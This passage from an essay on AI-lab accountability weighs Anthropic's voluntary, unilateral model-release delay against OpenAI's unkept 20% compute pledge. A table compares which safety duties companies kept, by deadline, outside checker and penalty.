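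Nothing in Anthropic's public policy seems to have required any of this. Version 3.4 of the RSP was still current on December 2. Its two promises to delay depend on what competitors have built. Anthropic had not said that either applied, even after it told investors in November that it had met its threshold for automated research. The policy has no threshold for hacking. It does require Anthropic to keep its filters against weapons misuse at least as strong as before, but the company judged that filters of that strength weren't good enough for new models. In his essay, Amodei calls the company's actions "voluntary and unilateral" and hopes to formalise them later.

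On the favourable reading, Anthropic's discretion worked. Nine months before the delay, it had dropped its general promise to pause, and many people expected that it would never hold a model back if that meant a real sacrifice. It nevertheless held models back over a danger that its thresholds did not cover. A company that followed only its written triggers would have released them. The delay was also longer than the one that a threshold triggered for OpenAI's Astra, which OpenAI released less than four weeks after announcing that it would slow down.

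Yet the people who chose to stop can choose to start again, and Anthropic has published no test that its safeguards must pass first. The decision also came at a convenient time. Amodei announced it in an essay calling for new laws, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and six companies were about to face the accord's first deadlines. Members of Congress had also been pressing the company. In a letter, the Office of Rep. Casar noted that OpenAI had put its largest planned training run on hold while it checked its safeguards, and asked whether Anthropic would do the same. When that pressure eases, or a rival gets further ahead, the same people could decide to resume.

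Outsiders see only the delays that a company announces. If Anthropic's leaders considered five delays this year and rejected three, outsiders would know about two and might conclude that the company's judgement was reliably cautious. A decision not to delay usually leaves no trace, whereas if a company ignores a written duty, somebody can point to the sentence that states it.

### What the kept duties had in common

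The duties that companies kept mostly had a near date and somebody outside who would notice a failure.

| Duty | Date | Who could check | Penalty | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 20% of computing power | Only the end of a four-year period | Nobody outside | None | Apparently not |
| Altman's pledge on access for evaluators | None | The evaluators and the press | Embarrassment | Not so far |
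| Anthropic's goal on finding jailbreaks | Yes | Readers of the public log | Embarrassment | Yes, early |
| Anthropic's goal on Claude's constitution | Yes | Readers of the public log | Embarrassment | Partly |
| Anthropic's Risk Reports | Every three to six months | METR and the Trust | Embarrassment | On time, but one part was weak |

The two Anthropic goals in the middle are the most useful comparison. The company set them on the same day, with similar confidence, and published them in the same log. One had a clear test, since the new system either did better than the bounty hunters or it didn't. The other was to have more "complete and systematic" measures, and it is hard to say when a company has achieved that. The clear test may explain why the first goal went better. But alignment may be the harder problem, and one pair of goals isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

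Putting someone in charge of a duty was not enough to ensure that OpenAI kept it. Its team had two well-known leaders and a stated budget, but other managers controlled the chips. Anthropic doesn't publish who is responsible for each Roadmap goal or how many people work on it, so readers can't tell from its record how much owners and budgets matter.

These cases also can't show that penalties are unnecessary. None of the duties that Anthropic kept required it to hold back a product or give up a large share of its computing power. OpenAI's pledge did require a large sacrifice, and it failed. Perhaps the prospect of embarrassment is enough to make a company write a report on time, but not to make it reassign a fifth of its chips. The November delay is the main sign that a company will make a large sacrifice without being forced, but no duty required that delay.

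Most of this evidence also comes from one company, Anthropic, which chose its own goals and graded the results. Anthropic looks better than a company that publishes no log, but it has also exposed more of its failures. Harder tests will come by January 1, 2027, when Anthropic's goals on record-keeping and cyberattack investigations are due and all six companies in the accord should have outside auditors.
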